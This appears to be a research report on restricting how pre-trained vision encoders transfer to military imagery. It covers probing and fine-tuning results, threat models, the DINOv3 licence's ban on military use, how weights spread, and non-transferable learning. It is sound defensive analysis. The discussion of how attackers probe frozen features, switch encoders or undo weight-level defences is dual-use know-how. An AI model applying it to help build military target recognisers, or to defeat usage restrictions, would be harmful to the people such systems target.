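# Preventing misuse of pre-trained vision encoders by restricting their transfer to sensitive domains such as military imagery

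## How a general vision encoder is turned to a restricted use

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, that other programs can use. Companies and universities train encoders on very large collections of pictures and release them so that other people can build an image search or a crop survey without training a large network. Because the features are general, people can also use them to build classifiers that the encoder's maker forbids. Meta's licence for its encoder DINOv3 bars military use, but features that help distinguish a van from a bus also help distinguish a tank from a howitzer. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make an encoder useless, or at least difficult to adapt, for a few chosen purposes while keeping it useful for most others.

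The running example is someone who has a few hundred labelled pictures of military vehicles and an encoder trained on everyday photographs, and who wants a program that names the vehicle in a new picture.

### What the features hold

Most current encoders are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small squares (a 512-by-512-pixel picture gives 1,024 squares of 16 by 16 pixels), turns each square into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in which each vector takes in information from the others. It outputs one vector per square and a summary vector for the whole picture, which has 4,096 entries in the largest DINOv3 model. Individual entries rarely correspond to anything nameable. The useful information is in the vectors' positions relative to each other. Pictures of similar things get vectors that are close together, so a simple rule can often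 separate one kind of thing from another.

These features carry over to new tasks because the training favours no particular task. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 7 billion parameters on about 1.7 billion web images by self-supervised learning, which uses no human labels. The network learns to give matching features to cropped or recoloured versions of the same photograph. To do that across such a large collection, it has to register shapes, parts, textures and their arrangement, which almost any later task also needs. A second family of encoders, descended from OpenAI's CLIP, learns from captions. An image encoder and a text encoder train together until they give a picture and its caption similar vectors.

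Siméoni and colleagues also tested how well such features transfer to other domains. They trained a second 7-billion-parameter model on 493 million satellite images and compared it with the web-trained one on Earth-observation tasks, leaving both encoders unchanged. The web model averaged 81.6% on six classification tasks, against 81.1% for the satellite model, and also scored higher on the segmentation tasks. The satellite model was better at estimating tree height. An encoder can thus do well in a domain its makers did not target, though it may have seen images from that domain during training. The web collection is large enough that it probably contains aerial photographs and pictures of tanks.

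### Three ways to adapt an encoder

At TNO, a Dutch research organisation, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment very close to the military imagery example. For *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, they gathered about 50 public pictures of each of 18 kinds of vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, self-propelled artillery and a military truck. For each kind, they trained on 16 pictures (288 in all), kept four for validation and tested on the rest.

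The easiest way is to use the encoder without further training. This works for encoders of the CLIP family, which come with a text encoder. The user encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a tank" for each class and assigns each picture to the phrase whose vector is nearest to the picture's, so no labelled pictures are needed. On a test with 18 classes, where random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time, an original CLIP model scored 34.8%, a later model called CLIPA-L/14 scored 55.6%, and PE-Core-G, the largest of Meta's Perception Encoder models, scored 88.5%.

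A class name does the work of a handful of labelled pictures, and Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, worked out how many. Suppose the pictures of a class scatter around its true centre with variance σ², and the vector of its name misses that centre with variance τ². The best estimate of the centre from n pictures with average x̄ and a name vector t is then

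(n·x̄ + κ·t) / (n + κ), where κ = σ²/τ².

The class name has the same weight in the estimate as κ extra pictures. For the CLIP-type encoders measured, κ was 4 or 8. With 16 pictures per class and κ = 4, the name contributes a fifth of the estimate, and its share shrinks as more pictures are added.

Probing leaves the encoder unchanged and trains only a head, a small model that takes the encoder's features as input and does one task. The simplest head computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest total. For 18 classes and DINOv3's 4,096 features, this head has 73,746 adjustable numbers, compared with 7 billion in the encoder. Each training picture goes through the encoder once, and training the head on the stored features then takes little computation. Bensaid and colleagues needed an average of 0.1 seconds per dataset for this step on one consumer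 graphics card. In the TNO experiment, a probe raised CLIPA-L/14's score from 55.6% to 84.0% (the paper's abstract gives 88.0%, but its results table and text give 84.0%).

Fine-tuning continues training the encoder's own weights on the new pictures, usually together with a head, whereas probing trains only the head. Fine-tuning requires access to the encoder's weights, enough memory to compute a gradient for every layer, and repeated passes through the whole network. It can also erase what the encoder learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. At TNO, fine-tuning reached 93.3% accuracy, cutting the probe's error by more than half.

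| | Using it as it is | Probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pictures | None, only class names | A few per class | A few per class; more reduce overfitting |
| Computing | One pass per picture | One pass per picture, then seconds | Many passes, with gradients for the whole network |
| Access | Features and a matching text encoder | Features | Weights that can be changed |
| CLIPA-L/14 on 18 military vehicles, from van Woerden and colleagues | 55.6% | 84.0% | 93.3% |

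The test set was small, with roughly 30 pictures per class, and the team ran each evaluation only once. A gap of two or three points would therefore mean little, but the gaps in the table are much wider. A more serious concern is that the probe may work poorly in bad weather, even though it looks strong on clean photographs. When the team covered 30% of each picture with simulated snow, the probe fell to 43.1%, below the 49.1% of the untouched encoder. Fine-tuning held up better and never did clearly worse than the untouched encoder.

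### How well frozen features now work

Recent encoders make it harder to justify treating fine-tuning as the real threat and probing as a weak substitute, though that view was long reasonable. On its page *Introducing DINOv3*, Meta tells developers that they can adapt the model with a lightweight adapter and "a small amount of annotated data", and independent evidence mostly supports this.

The closest civilian parallel to the running example is a Brazilian study, *Evaluating 2D and 3D-Aware Vision Foundation Models for Vehicle Attribute Recognition* (Delazeri, Lima and colleagues, 2026), which put linear heads on 14 unchanged encoders and tested them on 24,945 traffic pictures, many of them dark or partly blocked. With every class weighted equally, DINOv3 averaged 97.7% on vehicle type, 93.5% on make and 95.0% on model, out of 136 models. The best network from the dataset's original paper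 had reached 89.0%, 85.0% and 86.2%. A larger, non-linear head made DINOv3 slightly worse, which suggests that its features already separated the classes well enough for a linear head.

That dataset is large, so Bensaid and colleagues are a better guide to what a few hundred pictures can do. They averaged results over 11 standard datasets, ranging from aircraft and cars to textures and satellite scenes. A linear probe on DINOv3, without any text, scored 62.0% with one picture per class, 83.1% with eight and 86.2% with 16. PE-Core-L, a mid-sized Perception Encoder, scored 83.8% from class names alone and 91.4% with 16 pictures per class added. So an encoder without a text side performs poorly with one picture per class but well with eight.

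Object detection, where a program must also draw a box around each thing it finds, used to require fine-tuning the encoder. Siméoni and colleagues left DINOv3 frozen, trained a 100-million-parameter detector on top and scored 66.1 on COCO, a standard detection test. The best fine-tuned model in their comparison, with 2 billion trained parameters, scored 66.0. In biology, *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) also uses a frozen encoder, combining an 86-million-parameter DINOv3 with a plain logistic regression.

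Results vary more on images unlike everyday photographs. In the medical tests in *DDxBasis* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer of a DINOv3 model scored from 59.4% to 96.6%, depending on the dataset. Results also depend heavily on the encoder. On Delazeri's 136 car models, features from SAM 3, a network built to outline objects, scored 27.6%, while those from DINOv3 scored 95.0%.

If a defence obstructs fine-tuning but leaves the encoder's features unchanged, a probe trained on those features will be as accurate as before. With a strong encoder, the probe may be all the user wants.

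### What the attacker can reach

Papers on this subject disagree less about methods than about whom they are defending against, and most of the disagreement comes down to access.

In the most restrictive arrangement, the encoder stays on the provider's server and returns only features. This prevents fine-tuning but still permits probing, and 288 queries would have covered TNO's training set. *Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who knows nothing of the encoder's structure or weights, holds a small share of the restricted data (the paper suggests 10%), and may choose any head and any way of training it. The owner cannot see what the attacker's pictures show. The finished classifier still needs the server for every new picture, so it stops working when the provider closes the account, a dependence to which the paper gives little emphasis.

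A frozen copy removes that dependence. The user runs the encoder on their own machine, where nobody counts the queries, but cannot alter it, for instance because it ships inside a sealed product. If the copy also exposes its intermediate layers, the user may get more information from it than a server would return. *DDxBasis* combined evidence from 12 layers of a frozen encoder and beat a probe on the last layer by 1.8 to 29.9 points, depending on the encoder and the dataset. The large gains suggest that in unfamiliar domains some useful information sits in the earlier layers and is hard to read from the final features.

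Anyone can download, run and change open weights, which makes all three routes available. In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker with this access, who may also know that the model carries a defence and may try any fine-tuning strategy. The defender can act only before release, so any protection has to be in the weights. This report therefore calls such methods weight-level defences.

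Some attackers have the open weights but do not strictly need them, because they can afford to train their own model or can use a different encoder. Open-weight threat models commonly leave these attackers out. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe the convention of excluding anyone with the budget to train from scratch or to distil the model (train a new network to imitate its outputs). The exclusion helps isolate what a defence does, but it understates the real threat, since an attacker can switch encoders by downloading another one. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) compares 24 frozen encoders on a single task, from families including DINOv3, CLIP, SigLIP, EVA-CLIP and InternViT.

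Users with the same access can differ in effort, and Rosati and colleagues distinguish two regimes on that basis. In the safety regime there is no adversary, and the aim is to prevent accidental misuse, harden existing safeguards and limit the provider's liability. In the security regime there are motivated attackers with varying skill and budget. A student who trains a head on vehicle pictures that include some tanks falls under the safety regime, as does a developer who runs a standard fine-tuning script, sees poor results and moves on. An engineer who reads the paper on the defence and spends a month trying to undo it falls under the security regime.

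Checking whether training for the restricted use fails under ordinary settings is a fair test in the safety regime, but close to no test in the security regime, where the attacker can adapt. Rosati and colleagues accept that this applies to their own method. They prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training, though doing so makes the model larger.

### What a defence has to achieve

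Ding and colleagues sort the possible uses of an encoder into three groups. On the authorised domain, the kind of images the encoder is meant for, performance should stay as it was. On the restricted domain, the kind of images or task the provider wants to block, it should collapse. Admissible domains are all other uses, and a defence should reduce performance on them as little as possible. Deng and colleagues set much the same goals for the authorised and restricted domains, but specify that the protected model should do badly on the restricted domain both as released and after fine-tuning.

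The first two aims conflict whenever the domains share features. A defender wants to change the encoder so that its loss stays low on authorised images and rises on restricted ones. The features can be pictured as a set of directions, and the defender can safely erase only those that a military classifier would use and the authorised tasks do not. If the directions that both use are enough to tell the vehicles apart, the defender cannot block the classifier without harming the authorised tasks. One of TNO's 18 classes was a military truck, and it is hard to see how an encoder could be made bad at recognising that truck and stay good at recognising lorries. It would be easier to restrict tanks while authorising digits.

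The same overlap also harms admissible uses, and the defender has less warning of this because most of those uses go untested. An encoder that can no longer detect caterpillar tracks would also fail at counting excavators for a building firm. When Ding and colleagues blocked military vehicles, the admissible domain that lost the most performance was a set of weapon pictures from a video game.

To put a number on the damage, they use the relative accuracy drop:

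relative accuracy drop = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀

A₀ and A₁ are the accuracies of probes on the original and modified encoders, respectively. A good defence causes a relative drop from A₀ to A₁ that is near zero on the authorised domain and large on the restricted domain. If a defence had reduced the accuracy of TNO's probe from 84.0% to 42.0%, the relative drop would be 50%.

When an encoder becomes useless for a task, its accuracy falls to chance rather than to zero. Starting from 84.0% accuracy, a complete block would give a relative drop of about 93% with 18 equally common classes and about 40% with two. Drops on tasks with different numbers of classes are therefore not directly comparable, and a 50% drop on 18 classes leaves a classifier that is still far more accurate than guessing.

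It also leaves open whether the attacker still gains anything from the encoder. To judge this, Deng and colleagues use training from scratch as a baseline, measuring how well and how fast a model that starts from random weights learns from the same restricted data. If the protected encoder does no better, the attacker can ignore it and train from scratch instead, so this baseline is the worst outcome a defence can impose. If fine-tuning the protected model gives results between training from scratch and fine-tuning the original, they call it a partial success for the attacker.

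The height of this bar depends on how much data the attacker has. With 16 pictures per class, a network that starts from random weights can learn very little, so a defence that pushed the attacker down to that level would remove nearly all of the encoder's benefit. With a hundred thousand labelled pictures, training from scratch may work well, and even a perfect defence then mainly delays the attacker. Building a rival general encoder is a different and much larger task. The final training run of DINOv3's largest model took 61,440 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s, equivalent to about seven years on a single one, and Siméoni and colleagues estimate that the whole project took roughly 9 million.

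Few attackers would need to go that far while other encoders are free to download, so this measure overstates the defence's strength. If CLIPA-L/14 had been completely blocked, TNO could have switched to PE-Core-L, a model of nearly the same size, and scored 81.0% on the same vehicles with no training. The substitute is not always as good. On the 136 car models in Delazeri's test, the best encoder after DINOv3 reached only 66.9%, a loss of 28 points, although that comparison included no Perception Encoder or SigLIP model. The conventional network from the dataset's original paper, trained on thousands of labelled pictures, was less than nine points behind.

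## The DINOv3 licence: a ban on military use by contract

The easiest way to restrict an encoder is to leave it unchanged and have its users agree not to misuse it. Meta did this with DINOv3, the family of vision encoders it released in August 2025. A single sentence in the licence bans military use, but there is no technical barrier in the weights, so anyone who has them can probe or fine-tune them for military tasks. The ban can only affect people who know about it and have something to lose by ignoring it.

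### What Meta released

Meta reports that the largest DINOv3 model has six times as many parameters as its predecessor, DINOv2, and was trained on twelve times as many images. Siméoni and colleagues drew most of those images from a pool of about 17 billion in public Instagram posts. They used DINOv2 to compute features for the pool, grouped similar images into clusters and sampled evenly across the clusters, which left about a tenth of the pool. Sampling this way keeps common subjects, such as selfies and meals, from crowding out uncommon ones, which is probably one reason the encoder can handle subjects nobody planned for.

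That network is too large to run on most devices, so the team also trained smaller ones to imitate it. The largest of these performs about as well as the original at an eighth of the size, and Meta offers the smallest for hardware with little computing power.

The satellite version was trained on images from Maxar, a company that has sold imagery to both map makers and US intelligence agencies. Each pixel covers about 0.6 metres of ground. The model's main civilian use is measuring trees. On a French dataset, its average error in tree height was 2.02 metres, compared with 2.42 for an earlier specialist model. *CHMv2* (2026) used DINOv3 to map tree height worldwide at a resolution of one metre. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, uses DINO models to help civil society groups monitor reforestation.

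An army could use the same map to look for cover or a place to land a helicopter. But the satellite version is worse than the general one at finding objects. Siméoni and colleagues tested both on DIOR, an aerial dataset whose categories include aeroplanes, ships and harbours. A detector on top of the frozen web-trained model scored 80.5, ahead of the previous best of 79.5, while the satellite-trained model scored 76.6. Single vehicles are also near the limit of what such pictures can show, since the hull of a main battle tank is about seven metres long and would span only about 12 pixels. Holding back the satellite version would therefore have done little to hinder reconnaissance.

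### What the clause forbids

Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025) sets out the ban in one sentence, in the first of its eight sections. The user agrees not to use the model, or permit others to use it, for "any activities subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)" or for end uses that trade controls prohibit. ITAR governs US exports of weapons, military equipment, and related technical data and services. The licence defines trade controls as export and import rules, together with the sanctions of the United States, the United Nations, the European Union and the United Kingdom. It describes the prohibited uses as "including those related to military or warfare purposes", nuclear industries, espionage, and the development or use of guns or illegal weapons.

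The word "including" makes the clause ambiguous. On a wide reading, any military use breaks the licence. On a narrow one, the list only gives examples of what the sentence has already named, so a military use breaks the licence only if ITAR covers it or trade controls prohibit it. If a European army used DINOv3 to sort its own drone footage on its own computers and exported nothing, the wide reading would forbid this, but the narrow one may well permit it. Meta's policy for its language model Llama was less ambiguous. It listed "military" and "warfare" as separate items among the prohibited uses, as quoted in AIhub's *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (2024). A company lawyer would probably tell a client to assume the wide reading of the DINOv3 clause, but a defence ministry that wanted to use the model could make a reasonable case for the narrow one.

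Meta's *SAM License* (2025), which covers its object-outlining model SAM 3, repeats the sentence word for word. DINOv2 carries no such ban. Meta moved it to the Apache 2.0 licence, an open-source licence that permits use for any purpose, on 31 August 2023, according to The Decoder's *DINOv2* (2023). Apache 2.0 is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms, so Meta cannot add a military clause to the copies already in circulation.

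Export law does little to restrict who can get published weights. The US Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods and software with both civilian and military uses, exclude software that its owner has published without restrictions on redistribution. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control the weights of the most heavily trained models, but it exempted published weights, and in May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule. It is unclear whether DINOv3 counts as published, because Meta screens applicants and attaches conditions to redistribution. Export law restricts finished products more. A US company that builds a targeting system for a foreign army generally needs a licence to export it, whichever encoder it uses.

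### Whom the licence binds

A user accepts the DINOv3 licence by clicking a button, or by using or distributing any part of the model. Someone who accepts it on behalf of an employer binds the employer. Anyone who passes on the model, or something derived from it, must do so under the same agreement and supply its text. A user who fine-tunes DINOv3 into a vehicle detector owns the changes, but the ban also applies to any customer who buys the detector.

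It is uncertain how far this chain would hold in court. A judge would ask whether someone who downloaded a copy from a third party ever saw the terms. If there was no agreement, Meta would have to rely on copyright, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, which a training program computes. The licence also has no separate rule for the encoder's outputs. Running DINOv3 on pictures of tanks is plainly a use of the model, but it is less clear whether the licence covers a second network trained to imitate its features.

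If Meta learns of a breach, it can end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. Disputes go to the courts of California. But Meta has no right to inspect users' work, users have no duty to report what they build, and a classifier inside a weapon gives few outward signs of where its features came from. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukrainian companies encrypt the software on their drones to stop Russia from copying it. Encryption would hide a copy of DINOv3 equally well. If the US government infringed Meta's copyright, federal law would let Meta claim money but not a court order to stop the infringement. The ban on military use seems never to have come before a court.

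Meta may change the terms at any time, provided the new ones are "similar in spirit", and it did so within five days. Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025), in the version of 19 August, drops the requirement to display "Built with DINOv3". It also corrects the list of sections that remain in force after termination, which had referred to a nonexistent section 9. As a side effect, the list no longer includes the user's promise to cover Meta against other people's legal claims.

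### Getting hold of the weights

Meta does check who downloads from it directly. When DINOv3 came out, users of the forum Hacker News reported that they had to give contact details and a date of birth, then wait for approval. Some regretted the move away from Apache 2.0.

Meta does not publish its screening criteria, and they are hard to guess from the complaints of people who were refused access to SAM 3 and its update, SAM 3.1. urm15, in *Request for Manual Review of Rejected SAM 3 Access*, wanted to find beds and sofas in three-dimensional scans of rooms and saw no reason for the refusal. VSVedeneev, in *Request to Reconsider Rejected Access for Automotive Wheel Segmentation Research*, wanted to outline the parts of alloy wheels and offered to pledge not to use the model for military purposes. hallowheart, in *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, listed an affiliation with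 the Harbin Institute of Technology, a Chinese university that the US government put on its export blacklist in 2020. A trade-control check would explain the Harbin refusal. The furniture and wheel projects have no visible connection with anything the licence bans, so the screening either relies on information that applicants cannot see or makes mistakes. Only people with a grievance write such posts, so the posts do not show how common refusals are.

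The screening also applies only to people who request the models from Meta, and the licence allows others to redistribute them. The maintainers of timm, a widely used software library of vision models, keep their own copy of the largest satellite model. The page for that copy, *Model card for vit_7b_patch16_dinov3.sat493m*, has no access form and showed 2,185 downloads in a month. In China, Yanguan's *facebook/dinov3-vitb16-pretrain-lvd1689m on Ascend NPU* recommends downloading the model from the Chinese site ModelScope and describes running it on Huawei's Ascend chips.

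Such copies can be lawful as long as the licence goes with them. The licence does not make Meta's approval a condition of use, so an applicant whom Meta has refused, and who is not under sanctions, could apparently get a copy elsewhere and still be validly licensed. Meta's check gives it a list of names and deters some people, but it does not control who has the encoder.

### Open vision models in military use

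Armed forces build on openly released vision models, and the best-documented case is Ukraine. CSIS found from dozens of interviews with officers, officials and manufacturers that Ukrainian engineers increasingly start from existing open-source vision models because this saves time and money, especially for drones they expect to lose. They train small models on small datasets and run them on cheap chips. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation has raised the share of drone strikes that reach their target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, although much of that gain comes from no longer needing a skilled pilot and an unjammed radio link.

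Breaking Defense (2025) went further and reported that most of the algorithms guiding Ukraine's drones on their final approach are based on free open-source models. Its source was Kateryna Bondar, who also wrote the CSIS study, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence. Neither links the drones to a DINO model, and the largest DINOv3 model would not fit on the chips that CSIS describes.

European arms manufacturers have been testing open models too. Kongsberg, Rheinmetall and Hensoldt worked with TNO and others on *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026). The team ran eight families of public object detectors, none of them based on DINOv3, on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The frames showed T-72 tanks, armoured carriers and self-propelled howitzers, as well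 as civilian cars and people. Although the detectors only had to find persons and vehicles, without naming the type, the best of them reached an average precision of just under 30%. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that training on military images remains crucial, so such firms seem to need to train open models further before using them.

No public report documents DINOv3 in a fielded military system. The closest thing is research by Nathan Inkawhich at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025), in a manuscript dated 26 August 2025, twelve days after the licence. He tested 16 encoders on synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images from radio echoes and works at night and through cloud. Three of the ten recognition tasks used a standard set of ten ground vehicles, most of them military, and the other seven used a newer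 set of cars, buses, trucks and special vehicles. Inkawhich kept each encoder frozen and gave each new image the label of the training image with the most similar features.

| Encoder | Parameters | Ten ground vehicles, standard conditions | Average over ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base size | 86 million | 64.5% | 29.5% |
| DINOv3, satellite-trained | 304 million | 51.0% | 25.6% |
| DINOv3, web-trained | 304 million | 69.2% | 30.8% |
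| DINOv3, web-trained, largest | 6.7 billion | 72.9% | 34.4% |
| DINOv2, base size, after further training on about 110,000 radar images | 86 million | 96.5% | 61.6% |
| The same, with 68,000 more radar images | 86 million | 98.9% | 79.6% |

DINOv3 did poorly, as did every other encoder that had never seen radar. Inkawhich suspects that satellite images teach an encoder about scenes and web images teach it about objects, which would explain why the satellite version of DINOv3 did even worse. The best results came from DINOv2 after further training on 68,000 unlabelled radar images, but these came from the same collection as seven of the tasks, which inflates the score in the last row. The same training might have helped DINOv3 just as much, so the table does not show that DINOv2 is better. Among models of equal size with no radar training, DINOv3 scored 30.8% and DINOv2 28.9%, so a laboratory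 that obeyed the ban would lose about two percentage points on this kind of image.

Whether the tests broke the licence depends on how one reads the clause. They certainly relate to military purposes, but ITAR does not cover information in the public domain, and Inkawhich published the work. Meta may also have agreed to the tests privately. Inkawhich advises colleagues to be ready to switch to newer public models and gives DINOv3 as an example, which suggests that the ban has not ruled out using the model in a military laboratory.

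### When the user is a government

Meta has already made exceptions to Llama's ban on military use. In November 2024 it opened the model to US agencies working on defence and to their contractors. Fortune (2024) reported that the partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Scale AI, and that Scale AI was adapting Llama for national security missions. According to AIhub, the exception also covered Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Meta later added allies in Europe and Asia, along with NATO and European Union institutions (*Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, 2025).

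These announcements concern Llama, and Meta has published no equivalent for DINOv3 or SAM 3. But the DINOv3 licence allows any change that both Meta and the licensee sign, so Meta could lift the ban for customers it approves of without announcing it.

The same episode is the clearest example of the ban failing, because Llama's terms had prohibited military use but did not prevent it. As AIhub notes, Meta announced the exception three days after Reuters revealed that China had reworked Llama for its own military purposes. The timing does not prove that the revelation led to the exception.

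Insisting on limits may also harm the supplier. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in 2026, and the government argued that the company's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

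The parallel with DINOv3 is loose. Meta has no such influence over weights that others have already downloaded, so that argument would not apply to it. A government that disliked the DINOv3 clause would not need to negotiate either, because it could use a copy and leave Meta to decide whether to object. But Meta also wants the government's business for Llama, and the Anthropic case gives it a reason to hesitate before suing a defence ministry over an image encoder.

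### What a licence is good for

The main argument for the clause is that it deters law-abiding organisations. A defence contractor's lawyers check software licences because a breach could surface in an audit, a sale of the company or a dispute with a former employee. Meta can also refuse customers who ask to use the model for military work, without having to detect misuse. This argument is plausible, and the clause has little downside for Meta. But nobody seems to have measured how many military projects the clause has stopped or sent to another encoder, and the firms in Liezenga's study could find plenty of other models to test.

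The DINOv3 licence also shifts legal risk to the user and leaves Meta with almost no liability. The user accepts the model without any warranty, assumes the risks of using it and agrees to indemnify Meta if a third party sues over that use. Rosati and colleagues list protecting the provider as one aim of defences against casual misuse. These terms serve that aim but do little for people targeted by a weapon that uses the model.

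A contract can forbid a purpose without removing the ability, which no change to the weights could do. A museum that builds an app to name the tanks in its halls and an army that builds a target recogniser need much the same features, but only the army breaks the terms. A weight-level defence could hardly block the military truck in TNO's test set without harming the recognition of lorries. A licence avoids this trade-off because it leaves the model's accuracy on every permitted task unchanged.

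These restrictions work only if the user cares about the terms. An armed force at war or a company beyond the reach of US law has little reason to fear a court in California, and the licence does not make a military classifier less accurate or more expensive for them to train. It is most likely to affect civilian users who apply to Meta and are refused without a reason, and cautious firms whose work has some distant military connection. A user who would rather not break the terms can use DINOv2 instead, which Meta made free for any purpose two years before it wrote the ban.

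## Non-transferable learning: training a model to fail on a chosen domain

Unlike a licence, the remaining defences of this kind change the model itself. This research began with *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021; presented as a talk at ICLR 2022), which trains an image classifier to do well on one domain and badly on another.

Non-transferable learning was first developed for a commercial purpose. A good classifier is expensive to build, and its owner may want to prove that a stolen copy is theirs and to limit what paying customers do with it. Earlier tools for limiting use encrypted the weights with a secret key, but a customer with the key can run the model on any pictures. Wang and colleagues instead proposed restricting which data the model works on, which they called applicability authorisation. They gave the example of a company that trains a recommendation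 system on adults' data and wants it to fail for teenagers.

To prove ownership, the owner makes copies of the training pictures, raises the red value of every pixel in an even row or column, and treats these patterned copies as the restricted domain. The pattern hardly affects an ordinary network, which scored 99.5% with or without it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A network trained with non-transferable learning scored 98.9% on plain digits and 10.2% on patterned ones, which is about chance for ten digits. An owner who suspects theft can run patterned pictures through the suspect model and see whether it fails.

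The pattern can also serve as a password. The patterned pictures are then the authorised domain, and the model fails on everything else. On MNIST, the model scored 98.5% on patterned digits and averaged 13.0% on all other test sets. The team did not try to make the pattern hard to forge.

### The loss

The method treats a classifier as two parts, a feature extractor (in effect an encoder) and a head. Ordinary training lowers one number, the loss, which measures the model's error on labelled pictures. Wang and colleagues subtract a second term from it. With the settings they used, the loss is

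L = E_auth − min(1, 0.1 · E_restr · D), where D = min(1, 0.1 · MMD).

E_auth and E_restr are the model's errors on the authorised and restricted domains. For a picture with one correct label, the error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that label. The error is 0.105 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. Training lowers L, so it pushes E_auth down and, because of the minus sign, pushes E_restr and D up.

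The cap is there because the error has no upper limit. Without it, training could keep lowering L by making the model more and more confidently wrong about restricted pictures, even as its performance on authorised pictures got worse. Once the second term reaches 1, a larger error on restricted pictures no longer lowers L.

D measures how far apart the features of the two domains lie. It relies on a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two clouds of points. Every pair of pictures gets a similarity score of e^(−d²), where d is the distance between their features, so the score is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for distant ones. Then

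MMD = average similarity within the authorised domain + average similarity within the restricted domain − 2 × average similarity between the two.

MMD is zero when the two clouds coincide, because the three averages are then equal, and it approaches 2 when each cloud is tight and the two are far apart. The team's code combines several such scores, which fall off with distance at different rates, but the principle is the same.

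Wang and colleagues included the distance because training that only raised the error on the restricted domain might change the head and leave the features largely unchanged. Anyone with a few labelled images from that domain could then easily repair the head. Because the error is multiplied by the distance, raising the error does not improve the training objective while the features of the two domains coincide.

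Suppose a model gives the right label a probability of 90% on authorised pictures and 1% on restricted ones. Let the average similarity be 0.8 within the authorised domain, 0.7 within the restricted domain and 0.3 between them. MMD is then 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.9, and D is 0.09. The second term is 0.1 × 4.6 × 0.09 = 0.041, so the loss is 0.105 − 0.041 = 0.064. If training raises the similarity within each domain to 0.9 and lowers the similarity between them to almost zero, MMD doubles to 1.8 and the loss falls to 0.022. If the features of the two domains coincided, MMD would be zero and the loss would stay at 0.105 however badly the model did on restricted pictures.

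### Generated pictures as a stand-in

This loss needs pictures from the restricted domain. An owner who wants the model to fail on everything outside the authorised domain cannot collect pictures of everything else, so Wang and colleagues also built a version that needs only authorised pictures and generates the restricted ones.

The method uses a generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. A generator turns random noise and a label into a picture, and a discriminator learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. The pair first learns to imitate the authorised pictures. The researchers then freeze the discriminator and train the generator further, so that the features of its pictures move away from those of the originals, up to a set distance, while the discriminator can still recognise the label. They repeat this for five distances. Because the features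 would otherwise always move in the same direction, they also freeze larger and larger parts of the generator to obtain four different directions. The resulting pictures surround the authorised domain and lie close to it, and the loss treats all of them as restricted.

The idea is that a model that fails on data slightly different from its authorised domain will also fail on data that differs more. This mostly worked for digit images, even though the training images came only from the authorised set and the model was tested on datasets it had never seen.

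A company that sells a program for reading electricity meters might well want a model that fails on everything the company did not list. This is a poor fit for a general encoder, because the model would also fail on admissible uses that its maker did not list, and those uses are most of the reason to release it.

### Digits in five styles

The main experiments used five datasets of images of the digits 0 to 9: MNIST, USPS (digits scanned from envelopes), SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View), MNIST-M (MNIST digits on varied backgrounds) and SYN-D (computer-generated digits on noisy backgrounds). Each network started with weights pre-trained on everyday photographs and was then trained on 8,000 images from each domain. The results are averages over three runs.

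| Authorised digits | Authorised accuracy, ordinary training | Authorised accuracy, restricted set known | Relative drop on the other four sets | Authorised accuracy, generated stand-in | Relative drop on the other four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9% | 97.9% | 78% | 98.9% | 72% |
| USPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 80% | 98.9% | 83% |
| SVHN | 89.5% | 88.4% | 78% | 88.0% | 79% |
| MNIST-M | 91.3% | 89.2% | 80% | 89.1% | 81% |
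| SYN-D | 97.2% | 96.1% | 82% | 96.9% | 61% |

These drops are close to the largest possible. An ordinary network trained on MNIST averaged 53.2% accuracy on the other four sets, so falling to chance would be a relative drop of 81%. The largest single drop was from 97.0% to 11.7%, for a model with MNIST-M authorised and MNIST restricted. Some of the other drops matter less because there was little transfer to block. The ordinary MNIST network classified only 33.3% of the house numbers correctly.

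The weakest result came from the generated stand-in with SYN-D authorised, where the model still read 39.2% of MNIST digits, down from 60.4%.

The team also tested photographs, using VisDA, a collection of computer renderings and real photographs of 12 kinds of object. With the renderings authorised and the photographs restricted, accuracy on the photographs fell from 45.2% to 8.9%, while accuracy on the renderings fell only from 93.4% to 92.8%. Authorised accuracy was less steady on STL10, a set of small photographs on which an ordinary network scored 87.0%. With the generated stand-in, it ranged from 78.3% to 87.9% as the team varied the two weights in the loss, with no clear pattern.

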